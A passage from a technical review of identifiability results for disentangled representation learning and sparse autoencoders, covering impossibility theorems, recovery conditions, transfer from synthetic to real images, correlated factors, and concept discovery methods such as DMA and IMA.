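They also tested whether settings that work on a labelled dataset carry over to another dataset. For a random seed, metric and dataset, they picked the method and penalty strength with the highest score. They then trained a model with the same settings but a different seed, and compared it with a randomly selected model. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model.

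| Metric used for the comparison | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for selection | 80.7 | 59.3 |
| Different | 62.6 | 54.9 |

Random selection would succeed about half the time. The settings clearly helped only on the dataset and metric that Locatello and colleagues had used to choose them, and choosing them this way requires labels for that dataset. Good settings transferred well between only two datasets, dSprites and its coloured version. Even then, one could not tell from the settings which seed had produced a good run.

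The study also found little evidence that disentanglement has the practical benefit of letting a classifier learn to predict the factors from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues measured this by dividing a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers warn that this result might change with better models, since few of theirs were well disentangled.

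These experiments used small, mostly artificial images and a single family of models, so the percentages do not carry over to SAEs. Anyone who trains an SAE on real activations still faces the selection problem, though, because they also lack labels for choosing among runs. In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues mention one possible remedy, a 2019 proposal by Duan and colleagues to select models by their stability. But the theorem does not rule out every run converging on the same scrambled factors.

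### Does the theorem apply to sparse autoencoders?

Fel and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to SAEs because it assumes nothing about the kind of data. They think an SAE has no guarantee of recovering concepts unless its inductive biases match the way the network encodes them. They therefore treat success on synthetic data as strong evidence of that match.

The theorem is not specific to images, since x can also be an activation vector. But the proof also assumes that the generator can be any function, and SAEs do not meet this assumption because their decoder is linear and their codes are sparse.

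Requiring the decoder to be linear rules out the scrambled factors in the size-and-brightness example. Suppose a network stores size and brightness linearly. With brightness fixed at 0.5, raising the size from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the activation as far as raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first change raises each scrambled factor by 0.14, and the second raises each by 0.17. A linear decoder would turn these unequal steps into unequal movements of the activation, so it cannot reconstruct the activations from the scrambled factors.

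However, linearity does not rule out rotations. If the factors are Gaussian, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, and the rotated factors also work with a linear decoder. Uniform factors are easier to recover because a rotation turns their square of points into a diamond, in which each coordinate is more often near its middle value. For this reason, linear ICA can recover independent non-Gaussian factors, as Comon proved in 1994, although ordinary ICA does not work under superposition.

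SAEs rely on sparsity instead. In the size-and-brightness example, an input with size 3 and brightness 0 needs one atom from the true dictionary but two from the version rotated by 45 degrees, where its code is (2.12, 2.12). The true dictionary therefore gives sparser codes if most inputs have only one active factor. If both factors are always active, each dictionary generally needs two atoms per input, and sparsity cannot distinguish them. If size is always twice the brightness, sparsity even favours a wrong answer, because a single atom along (2, 1) rebuilds every input and gives a sparser code than the two true factors.

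Sparse factors also violate the density premise, since they are exactly zero on many inputs, but that alone would not make them recoverable. If the generator can be any function, the same construction can scramble the values of two factors on inputs where both are active and leave all other inputs unchanged. The SAE therefore needs linearity to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

The theorem does not rule out recovery by an SAE if the network stores sparse factors linearly, but somebody has to show that it does. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can rarely verify such assumptions in practice, and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations. They also doubt that a linear method can represent the nonlinear structure of large networks.

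Zheng and colleagues study which factors can be recovered when the generator is nonlinear but smooth and invertible. The answer depends on which factors influence which measured variables. If factors 1 and 2 influence one variable, and factors 2 and 3 influence another, a method can separate the shared factor 2 from the other two, and factor 1 from factor 3. With enough variety in these patterns, it can recover every factor. During training, they add a bias towards solutions in which each variable depends on few factors. If every factor influences every variable, all the factors are shared and the result separates none of them. This is a concern for activations, because a feature whose direction has no zero entries affects every dimension.

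### Recovery conditions for sparse autoencoders

Mathematicians studied the recovery of sparse factors long before SAEs. In 2012, Spielman and colleagues gave an algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes when the codes are random and sparse enough. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes recent recovery theorems for SAEs as analogues of that work because they also rest on specific assumptions about the data.

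Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, assume that each activation is a weighted sum of feature directions with non-negative weights. Their theorem covers more features than dimensions, and the method need not know the number of features. It has four main conditions:

- Each input contains at most s features, where s stays constant as the total number of features n grows.
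- A feature's average strength, when it is present, is not close to zero.
- No feature shares more than a small part of its appearances with any other single feature. That part must be much smaller than 1/√n.
- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

When two dictionaries satisfy these conditions and fit the same data, one contains the smallest possible set of features, and the other can differ from it only by reordering, rescaling or splitting those features, apart from a small error. Splitting a dog feature, for example, might give separate atoms for dogs facing left and dogs facing right. The result is therefore slightly weaker than recovery up to order and scale.

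The third condition is strict. The default DINOv2 dictionary has 3,840 atoms, and with that many features, 1/√n is 1.6 per cent. A feature for wheels would have to occur with a feature for cars far less than 1.6 per cent of the time. Most photographs of wheels would violate that limit if the network has separate features for the two. Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active per input, and an SAE with 2,048 atoms. The share of recovered features dropped sharply as the overlap approached 1/√256, or about 6 per cent. The condition therefore seems to reflect a real difficulty in training, at least with their algorithm.

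That algorithm adjusts each atom's bias, which changes how often the atom fires. Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version recovers all the features if the directions are random Gaussian vectors and the inputs meet further conditions. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs. It also applies only for large n, so it does not show how few features must be active to guarantee recovery in a layer with 768 dimensions.

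Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They study an SAE without biases whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, and data in which each factor is independently zero with probability S. If the network stores its factors in pairs of opposite directions or in regular polygons, the true directions minimise the SAE's reconstruction error, but the codes computed with them can still be wrong.

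In their first example, three factors have the values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), and the network stores the second and third in opposite directions. These two largely cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the second factor, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. No other encoder could reliably do better, because the factor values (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation.

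The second example uses three directions 120 degrees apart and the factor values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which does not reconstruct the activation exactly, although (0.4, 0.2, 0) would have. Neither code matches the true values, but the encoder is partly responsible for the SAE's error, because the SAE lost more than the overlap between the directions required.

Cui and colleagues proved that such errors disappear as S approaches 1, because an active factor is then almost always the only one active. If the SAE also has exactly as many atoms as there are factors, and no two directions form an acute angle, the correct solution is the only optimal one. In a test with 200 factors in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer factors on average as the data became sparser.

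Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. This goes further than their theorems, which cover a simple encoder and particular arrangements of directions. Nobody knows how sparse a network's true factors are, either. Chen and colleagues allow several features to be active at once because they assume nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with one another much less. Their theorem also concerns only the directions, while Cui and colleagues also require correct code values.

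Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes of two SAEs nearly agree. Both SAEs must have low reconstruction error on almost every input. The codes must also be varied, so that no atom is active in every input, no two atoms always occur together, and the code values of the active atoms spread over a range of combinations. The last condition concerns the dictionary D. Take all atoms that are active in either of two inputs, and let z be any vector of weights on those atoms. Then

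(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

must hold for a small δ. Atoms that occur in the same pair of inputs must therefore be nearly perpendicular, while other atoms may point in similar directions. Nelson and colleagues call this an approximate restricted isometry property, and researchers can estimate it from a trained SAE. The classical version has to hold for every possible combination of atoms, which is far too many to check.

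This theorem guarantees that training runs agree with each other, but not that they recover the true dictionary and codes. Training runs would recover them if the true dictionary and codes also met the theorem's conditions and an SAE encoder could compute those codes, because they would then count as one of the two solutions.

The table compares the main conditions with what researchers know about real networks.

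| Condition | Where it is needed | Status for real networks |
|---|---|---|
| The network stores factors linearly | Chen and colleagues, Cui and colleagues | Holds for some concepts, but there are apparent exceptions, such as days of the week |
| Few true factors are active at once | Chen and colleagues; Cui and colleagues need almost always at most one | Unknown, since researchers choose k for a TopK SAE themselves |
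| Factors rarely occur together | Chen and colleagues | Unknown, and doubtful for objects and their parts |
| True directions are nearly perpendicular | Chen and colleagues | Unknown, since researchers can measure only learned atoms |
| Atoms used in the same pair of inputs are nearly perpendicular | Nelson and colleagues | Measurable for a trained SAE |
| Reconstruction error is low on almost every input | Nelson and colleagues | Measurable, but some error remains |

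On the last point, Fel and colleagues found that a TopK SAE with 2,000 atoms left about 10 per cent of the variance in DINOv2 activations unexplained. Measuring the learned atoms to check the conditions on the true factors would be circular. If an SAE merged "wheel" and "car" into one atom, the two would seem never to occur together as separate features.

### Learning from pairs of inputs

Another way around the theorem is to use more information than separate, unlabelled observations provide. Researchers in nonlinear ICA have used observations that belong to the same group or follow one another in time. Pairs of inputs that differ in only a few factors can also help. In the numerical example, reducing only the size from 0.9 to 0.6 changes one original factor but both scrambled factors, which fall from 0.82 to 0.57. If researchers know that few factors change within each pair, they have a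 reason to prefer the original description.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between a model's activations on two texts, encodes it as a few concept changes, and reconstructs it with a linear decoder. Nobody has to label the concepts or know which ones changed.

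Subtraction also cancels out the concepts that are the same in both texts, so the model only has to separate the ones that vary within pairs. A network may store far more concepts than it has dimensions, but the theorem requires only that the varying concepts fit into the available dimensions without overlapping in a way that makes them inseparable.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The network stores concepts linearly.
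- Different changes in the varying concepts always produce different changes in the activation, so there can be no more varying concepts than dimensions.
- The observed changes span the whole space of possible concept changes.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays constant must between them include changes in every other varying concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

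The fourth assumption permits pairs that differ in many concepts. With three concepts, every pair could differ in two of them, as long as all three combinations occur. The assumption fails if two concepts always change together. Without a sparsity constraint, Joshi and colleagues can guarantee recovery only up to an invertible linear transformation, which may mix all the concepts. Limiting the average number of changes in the code leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined. But the proof sets this limit at the true average number of changes, which users do not normally know.

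Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. They built word pairs with known differences and scored the methods by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The comparison included published SAEs from the GemmaScope collection, three types of SAE they trained themselves, and a linear probe, a classifier trained with concept labels.

| Word pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | SAEs | Linear probe |
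|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender changes | 0.90 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, up to both change | 0.89 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about disentanglement because only one concept varies within the pairs. The last row is the most informative, showing that correlation between the concepts makes the SAEs perform much worse but barely affects the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from changes in one concept at a time. Even so, an MCC of 0.90 can occur with substantial mixing, since the 70/30 mixture had an MCC of 0.92.

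The advantage was smaller on some ordinary text datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.76 and the GemmaScope SAE 0.74. On prompts about refusing requests, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, while the labelled probe reached 0.90. These datasets provide contrasting pairs, so they are easier to use than a plain collection of texts.

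Joshi and colleagues suggest that users could also pair any two texts from a dataset at random. Such pairs are easy to collect, but they may differ in almost every concept. If the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and most of them vary within the pairs, the second assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. The experiments with language models also differ from the theorem's setting. The proof assumes as many latents as varying concepts, but Joshi and colleagues used as many latents as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, the MCC fell substantially when they increased the number of latents beyond the number of varying concepts, although the learned directions became more accurate for steering activations.

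## Disentanglement methods on correlated factors and camera images

Locatello and colleagues used small, mostly artificial images whose factors varied independently. Photographs contain camera and surface effects that simple renderings leave out, and factors in the real world tend to be correlated. Researchers around the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, several of whom had worked on the 2019 study, examined these differences in three further studies.

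### One robot arm, rendered and photographed

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduced MPI3D, a dataset that shows the same scene in three versions. A robot arm holds a 3D-printed object inside a closed, evenly lit box. The object comes in six colours, six shapes and two sizes. The camera has three heights, the background has three colours, and each of the arm's two joints takes 40 positions. The dataset includes one photograph of every combination, which gives 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 images of real objects.

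The other two versions contain the same combinations as computer renderings. One is deliberately simple, and the other is hard to distinguish from the photographs, partly because Gondal and colleagues rendered it from the design files they had used to build the equipment. They trained the six methods of the 2019 study on each version, with five penalty strengths and three random seeds, for a total of 270 models.

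Models trained on renderings had much lower MIG scores on photographs than models trained on photographs. FactorVAE models trained on the simple renderings failed completely to reconstruct photographs. Those trained on the realistic renderings almost always reproduced the background colour, camera height and arm position, but often got the object wrong. The object is small, and Gondal and colleagues suggest that the models mainly capture whatever changes the most pixels.

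*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) compares the FactorVAE scores of DEAR, a weakly supervised model, and the unsupervised TCVAE for transfer between the photographs and the realistic renderings. With seven factors, the chance score is about 0.14.

| Training images | Test images | DEAR | TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings | Renderings | 0.954 | 0.580 |
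| Photographs | Photographs | 0.958 | 0.579 |
| Renderings | Photographs | 0.488 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | Renderings | 0.557 | 0.344 |

Photographs were no harder than renderings for a model trained on photographs. Performance dropped when a model was trained on one kind of image and tested on the other. DEAR outperformed TCVAE in all four cases, although two methods are too few to say much about rankings.

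Gondal and colleagues also tested whether simulated images can help researchers choose a method and penalty strength for a model that will be trained from scratch on photographs. They compared the combination that scored best in simulation with a random combination, using randomly chosen metrics and a random seed. The chosen combination did better on photographs 72 per cent of the time when it was selected on the realistic renderings, and 78 per cent when it was selected on the simple ones. They were surprised that the simple images worked better, but with three seeds per combination the gap may be noise.

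When Locatello and colleagues ran a similar test between unrelated datasets, the chosen settings were only slightly better than random ones. The higher figures for MPI3D probably depend on its three versions sharing the same scene and factors. Gondal and colleagues also selected the method and penalty strength together, so their percentages don't show how well either would transfer alone.

Newer methods score much higher on the simple renderings. The method proposed in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reached a DCI disentanglement of 0.710, against 0.300 for the best VAE in the comparison. It also came first on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, but the paper used a different score there, so the results don't show how much of its lead carried over.

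### From a simulated robot to a real one

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, used a dataset of images of a robot finger that moves a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the angles of the finger's three joints and the cube's colour, rotation and position along two axes. The finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations are impossible and the factors are not fully independent. The dataset contains one million simulated images, which are a small sample of about 1.5 billion possible combinations. It also contains 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

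Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs on the simulated images. Half learned from single images, and the other half learned with weak supervision from pairs of images that differed in exactly one unlabeled factor. The models also varied in β, the number of latents, how gradually β took effect, and whether the training images contained added noise. The network from the 2019 study was too small for these images, and no model that used it captured all seven factors, so the researchers built a larger one.

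Only weakly supervised models reached high disentanglement, and 29 per cent of them had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99. Weakly supervised models with low reconstruction error tended to have high DCI scores, so researchers could pick good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues had found no dependable way to do that for unsupervised models.

To test transfer, Dittadi and colleagues trained predictors to read the factor values from the codes and applied them to unfamiliar images. When the cube had a colour that the encoder had seen but the predictor had not, more disentangled codes gave lower errors. The link was strong for predictors made of decision trees and mild for neural networks, which can separate mixed latents themselves. It weakened when the colour was also new to the encoder. On photographs of the real robot, they call the link "minor at best". The abstract's claim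 that disentanglement is a good predictor of performance on unfamiliar data holds only when the images are familiar to the encoder.

Adding noise to the training images helped more. With it, the average error for the cube's position on photographs was below 5 per cent of the range along each axis. The researchers had designed part of the noise by eye to imitate the uneven lighting in the photographs, so the photographs had some influence on training. The test also measured only prediction error, which can be low even if each latent no longer follows a single factor.

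Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, measured that difference directly. They trained weakly supervised models on synthetic images, applied them to photographs and tried to predict each factor from the whole code and from the single latent that encoded it best. One group of models was trained on coloured two-dimensional shapes. When these models were applied to photographs of household objects in 51 categories, a classifier identified the right category 86 per cent of the time from the whole code but only 37 per cent from the best latent, because the information was spread over several latents. DCI disentanglement was 0.08.

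Factors that looked similar in both datasets transferred better. On photographs of objects on a turntable, the same models predicted scale nearly as well from one latent (33 per cent) as from the whole code (39 per cent). They could not predict how far the turntable had rotated, because training on flat shapes gives no information about rotation in depth. Further unsupervised training on the photographs usually improved predictions from the whole code, but did little to improve modularity or compactness. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that this training never did harm, but DCI disentanglement fell from 0.10 to 0.05 in one transfer between two sets of photographs.

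All these models learned from pixels, whereas concept extraction starts from the activations of a trained network, which may already leave out some differences between renderings and photographs. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) comes closer to concept extraction because its models took features from a pretrained network as input. They learned from synthetic textured shapes and then processed real microscope images. Classification accuracy was significantly higher with these features than with the plain images, though accuracy does not measure how separate the latents are.

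Real data with known factors are still scarce. *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that aimed to move the field beyond synthetic benchmarks. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) proposes using vision-language models, which process both images and text, to find and label the factors in real videos. Of the six datasets in the paper's benchmark for sequences, only one, a set of air-quality records, consists of real measurements.

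### Why correlated factors merge

Foot length and body height are separate properties, but taller people usually have longer feet. A model trained on photographs of people might therefore encode both in one latent for overall size. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give this example and study the problem by making two factors correlated in existing datasets. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they sample training images with probability

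p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²))

A single parameter, σ, controls how far the two values can differ. A small σ keeps them close, and an infinite σ makes them independent. All other factors remain independent.

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models on variants of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, using the six VAE methods of the 2019 study. They trained another 1,380 models to test remedies. To measure how strongly two factors share latents, they linked each factor to the latents that help predict it, then deleted the links weaker than a rising threshold. The entanglement score is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected. The table gives the results for object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D. Its second column gives the probability of a pair of opposite extremes, such as the smallest size with the largest angle, relative to that of a pair of equal values.

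| σ | Relative probability of opposite extremes | Entanglement of size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller elsewhere. For the two arm joints in MPI3D, the score rose from 0.16 with independent factors to 0.20 at σ = 0.2.

The cause is the assumption that latents are independent. Suppose size and brightness are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8. If one latent follows size and the other brightness, a VAE with independent latents assigns large dark objects the same probability as large bright ones, although large dark objects are much rarer in the data. The sum and the difference of size and brightness are independent, so a model with one latent for each, rescaled to a variance of 1, can match the data exactly. The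 average log-likelihood per image is lower for the model with separate size and brightness latents, by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51.

Sum and difference are also the latents of the mixed code. Träuble and colleagues saw the same pattern in models trained on strongly correlated data, where one latent followed both factors as they increased together and another followed the small deviations from that trend. They proved that if the true factors are dependent and the model's latents are independent, the model can reach the best possible likelihood only by mixing the factors. This is worse than in the 2019 theorem, where the true and scrambled factors fit the data equally well. More data would not help, but the proof concerns only likelihood, and other biases in the models still kept weakly correlated factors mostly separate.

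Correlation can also change which method looks better. When size and angle were independent, FactorVAE separated them better than β-VAE, with an entanglement of 0.03 against 0.08. When they were correlated at σ = 0.2, FactorVAE did worse, with 0.48 against 0.38. FactorVAE directly penalises dependence among latents, so dependence among the true factors would plausibly affect it more. These results cover one pair of factors in one dataset, but each figure is an average over 30 models.

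The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation increased, partly because they average over all factors and only two had merged. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI clearly reflected the merging. A benchmark with correlated factors therefore needs scores for individual pairs.

Small amounts of extra information largely solved the problem. Replacing the two mixed latents with a linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement at σ = 0.2 from 0.38 to 0.17. The regression could fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when the correlation spread over more than two latents. Weak supervision from pairs that differed in one factor often gave perfect DCI scores at every correlation strength, even though the pairs followed the correlation.

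Some newer theory doesn't assume that factors are statistically independent. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) instead distinguishes factors by how they act on the observations. It allows correlated factors, but each must be able to vary at least slightly on its own from any starting point, which rules out two factors that always change together.

### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers can mean three different things when they say that a result on synthetic data transfers to real data.

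| What transfers | What a researcher does with real data | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Applies it without retraining | Poor on MPI3D; on household objects, the information survived but the separation did not |
| A ranking of methods | Trains the method that came first | Similar across the versions of MPI3D, but correlation can reverse it |
| A chosen setting | Trains with the same hyperparameters | Useful within MPI3D, close to chance between unrelated datasets |

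The entry for rankings on MPI3D is based on combinations of method and penalty strength. Gondal and colleagues found that ranking these combinations by DCI score gave a similar order on all three versions of the dataset.

A benchmark for concept extraction does not need trained models to transfer, because researchers who want to explain a vision model train a new dictionary on its activations rather than reuse one trained on artificial vectors. The poor transfer of trained VAEs is therefore not an argument against synthetic benchmarks, but it does suggest that a published SAE may work poorly on a new kind of image.

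The ranking of methods does have to transfer, because researchers use a benchmark to decide which method to train. If they also use it to choose k or the number of atoms, those settings have to transfer too. For both, realistic correlations may matter more than realistic images. Simple renderings of MPI3D were at least as useful as realistic ones for choosing a method and penalty strength, while changing σ alone was enough to reverse the order of FactorVAE and β-VAE. Accordingly, later tests of concept discovery and the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench include correlated factors.

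Gondal and colleagues could check their rankings of methods on real photographs because they knew every factor in the images. No such check exists for the activations of a trained network. Researchers can instead vary the correlations, the number of factors and how often each one occurs in synthetic data, and see whether the same method still performs best.

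## Concept discovery from drawn bars to bird photographs

Träuble and colleagues needed labels or image pairs to separate factors that a VAE had merged. Leemann and colleagues tried to separate factors without either, using only the activations of a trained network. They were the first to study when concept discovery on trained networks is identifiable. They gave four sets of conditions that guarantee recovery, and ran tests on data ranging from computer-drawn bars to photographs of birds.

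Their motivating example is a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to rely on the darkness. A concept-based explanation can reveal this only if it separates darkness from the concepts that usually occur with it.

### Four sets of conditions

A generator g turns K factor values z into an image x = g(z), which has far more pixels than there are factors. The encoder f, which is the trained network up to some layer, turns the image into an activation e with K numbers. Leemann and colleagues assume that

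e = f(g(z)) = Dz

where D is an invertible K × K matrix whose columns are the directions in which the network stores the factors. The network may therefore mix the factors, but only linearly, and it may not lose any of them. It does not matter how anyone trained the network. If an explanation concerns only one region of activation space, the equation has to hold only there. The task is to find a matrix M that undoes the mixing up to order and scale.

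| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on D | Condition on images and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular columns of length 1 | None |
| ICA | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Invertible | None |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Invertible | Each factor changes its own pixels, and the encoder ignores all other changes |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | Invertible | The factors' effects on the pixels are perpendicular and vary in relative strength, and the encoder ignores all other changes |

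Leemann and colleagues extended the classical guarantees for PCA and ICA to trained networks. PCA returns a rotation M, and D is also a rotation, so their product MD rotates the factors into the codes. PCA makes the codes uncorrelated, so MD must keep the factors' covariance matrix diagonal. When the factors' variances all differ, only rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs do this.

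ICA does not need perpendicular directions, but independence rules out the wrong rotations only because at most one factor is Gaussian.

### How DMA and IMA use the pixels

Darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated, so neither PCA nor ICA is guaranteed to separate them. DMA and IMA instead rely on how the factors affect the image. The generator's Jacobian J_g has one row per pixel and one column per factor. Each column gives the change in every pixel when one factor changes slightly and the others stay constant. Correlations between factors in the dataset don't affect J_g, because each column describes one factor alone.

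DMA requires that no pixel respond to more than one factor. In symbols,

|J_g(z)|ᵀ |J_g(z)| is diagonal for every z,

where |·| replaces each entry with its absolute value. The affected pixels may differ from image to image, so a bird's wing can be anywhere in the picture.

IMA requires only that the columns of the Jacobian be perpendicular:

J_g(z)ᵀ J_g(z) is diagonal for every z.

Under IMA, two factors may change the same pixels as long as the products of their effects on each pixel sum to zero. For example, raising a white bar on a black background brightens the pixels along its upper edge and darkens those along its lower edge, while thickening it brightens both edges. The products are positive at the upper edge and negative at the lower one, so they sum to zero. Position and thickness therefore satisfy IMA but not DMA.

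*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced IMA with the example of microphones recording several people talking at a party. Each speaker's position determines how the voice reaches the microphones, and nobody has fine-tuned the positions to one another. In high dimensions, directions chosen independently at random are nearly perpendicular. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) proved that factors whose effects on the pixels are random in this way approximately satisfy IMA with high probability when pixels far outnumber factors. But effects on real images are not random. A brighter lamp and a longer exposure both brighten nearly every pixel, so their effects are far from perpendicular.

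Researchers do not know the generator of real images, so they have to look for the same patterns in the encoder. Its Jacobian J_f describes how strongly each activation coordinate responds to each pixel. This works only if the encoder is what Leemann and colleagues call lazy, meaning that it responds only to changes that the factors can cause. If v is a change to the image that is perpendicular to every column of J_g, then

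J_f v = 0.

For a lazy encoder that has separated the factors, each row of J_f is a rescaled column of J_g. DMA therefore searches for an M that makes the rows of MJ_f disjoint, and IMA for one that makes them perpendicular. In practice, both minimise the average over many images of

‖RRᵀ − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and R is MJ_f with each row rescaled to length 1. DMA first takes the absolute value of every entry.

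Perpendicular rows are not always enough. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky whose left and right halves are separate factors. If the image is reduced to two pixels, one for each half, and the network stores the sum and difference of their brightness, the rows of J_f are (1, 1) and (1, −1). These rows are already perpendicular, so they satisfy IMA even though each mixes both factors. They violate DMA because both use both pixels, and DMA returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead. Leemann and colleagues say that the two factors could equally be "lower sky" and "upper sky", but no weighted sum of the left and right halves gives an upper half. The mixtures that IMA cannot exclude are overall brightness and left-right contrast.

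Their theorem for IMA therefore adds a condition they call non-equal magnitude ratios, which requires that between some pair of images, the strength of each factor's effect changes by a different ratio. If the network responds half as strongly to the left pixel in a second image, the rows become (½, 1) and (½, −1). Their dot product is ¼ − 1 = −¾, so the rows are no longer perpendicular and IMA rules out the mixture.

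When the conditions hold exactly, no search is necessary. DMA needs one image and IMA needs two. DMA's solution comes from inverting the block of J_f formed by K pixels whose columns are linearly independent. These guarantees are stronger than those IMA usually gives. For nonlinear generators, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) proves only a weaker form of identifiability and describes exceptional wrong solutions. Leemann and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the network has already undone all the nonlinearity.

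### Drawn bars

Leemann and colleagues first checked their theorems on two synthetic datasets whose Jacobians they could calculate exactly. FourBars consists of greyscale images in which three bars change between black and white and a fourth moves up and down. Each factor affects its own pixels, as DMA requires, but all the factors have equally strong effects, which violates the additional condition for IMA. ColorBar has a single bar that changes in colour, width and vertical position. These factors share pixels but satisfy both conditions for IMA.

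The results matched the theory. On FourBars only DMA recovered the factors perfectly, with a DCI of 1, and on ColorBar only IMA did. However, the researchers calculated encoders that met the assumptions instead of training them, and then mixed the outputs with a random matrix. The experiment confirms that the conditions matter, in line with the proofs, but it does not test whether trained networks meet them.

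Leemann and colleagues also tested the methods with inexact gradients. They altered FourBars so that both methods could solve it, then added noise to the Jacobians. Both scored above 0.9 without noise, and their scores fell as the noise increased, with IMA always slightly behind DMA. This may explain why DMA also did better on trained networks, even though IMA places a weaker condition on the images.

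### Correlated factors in trained networks

The next experiments used Shapes3D, the dataset of rendered rooms. Leemann and colleagues correlated one pair of factors at a time using Träuble and colleagues' method, at a moderate strength (σ = 0.4). They trained four types of VAE on three such pairs, with five random seeds each, and applied the four methods to the latents. They computed DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated images so that the correlation would not distort the score.

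The table shows the result behind the study's headline gain of 29 per cent, alongside the average over all 12 combinations of VAE and factor pair.

| Directions | β-VAE, floor and background colour correlated | Average of 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The VAE's own latents | 0.497 | 0.584 |
| PCA | 0.263 | 0.337 |
| ICA | 0.574 | 0.506 |
| IMA | 0.617 | 0.598 |
| DMA | 0.641 | 0.632 |

DMA came first in 11 of the 12 combinations, but on average it improved on the VAE's latents by only about 8 per cent. Some of the individual gains are well within the margin of error. In the one exception, a FactorVAE with orientation and size correlated, DMA lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556.

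The 29 per cent also depends on an unusually low starting point. With the same two colours more strongly correlated (σ = 0.2), the β-VAE's own latents scored 0.666 and DMA scored 0.645. With no correlation, the scores were 0.650 and 0.690. At σ = 0.2, the other three VAEs did gain from DMA, by 0.03 to 0.11.

However, the gain was larger for the two correlated factors alone, where DMA raised the β-VAE's DCI from 0.579 to 0.868. The measured effect also depends on the score used. In the headline case, DMA nearly doubled MIG, from 0.309 to 0.594, but slightly lowered the FactorVAE score, from 0.834 to 0.813.

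Leemann and colleagues also drew all the factors from a Gaussian distribution, for which ICA is not guaranteed to work, and varied the correlation between floor and background colour. Their methods scored on average 0.145 above the β-VAE up to a correlation of 0.85. The advantage disappeared at higher correlations, possibly because the VAE had encoded both colours in a single direction. If so, D is no longer invertible, and no M can separate the factors. DMA and IMA can work on correlated data, but they still depend on what the network learned from those data.

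The photographs in MPI3D were harder. DMA or IMA gave the best result in 7 of 12 combinations, and the VAE's own latents did in the other 5. No score exceeded 0.39. The β-VAE reproduced the background well but blurred the robot arm and the object, so its latents may have contained too little information about them for any method to recover their factors.

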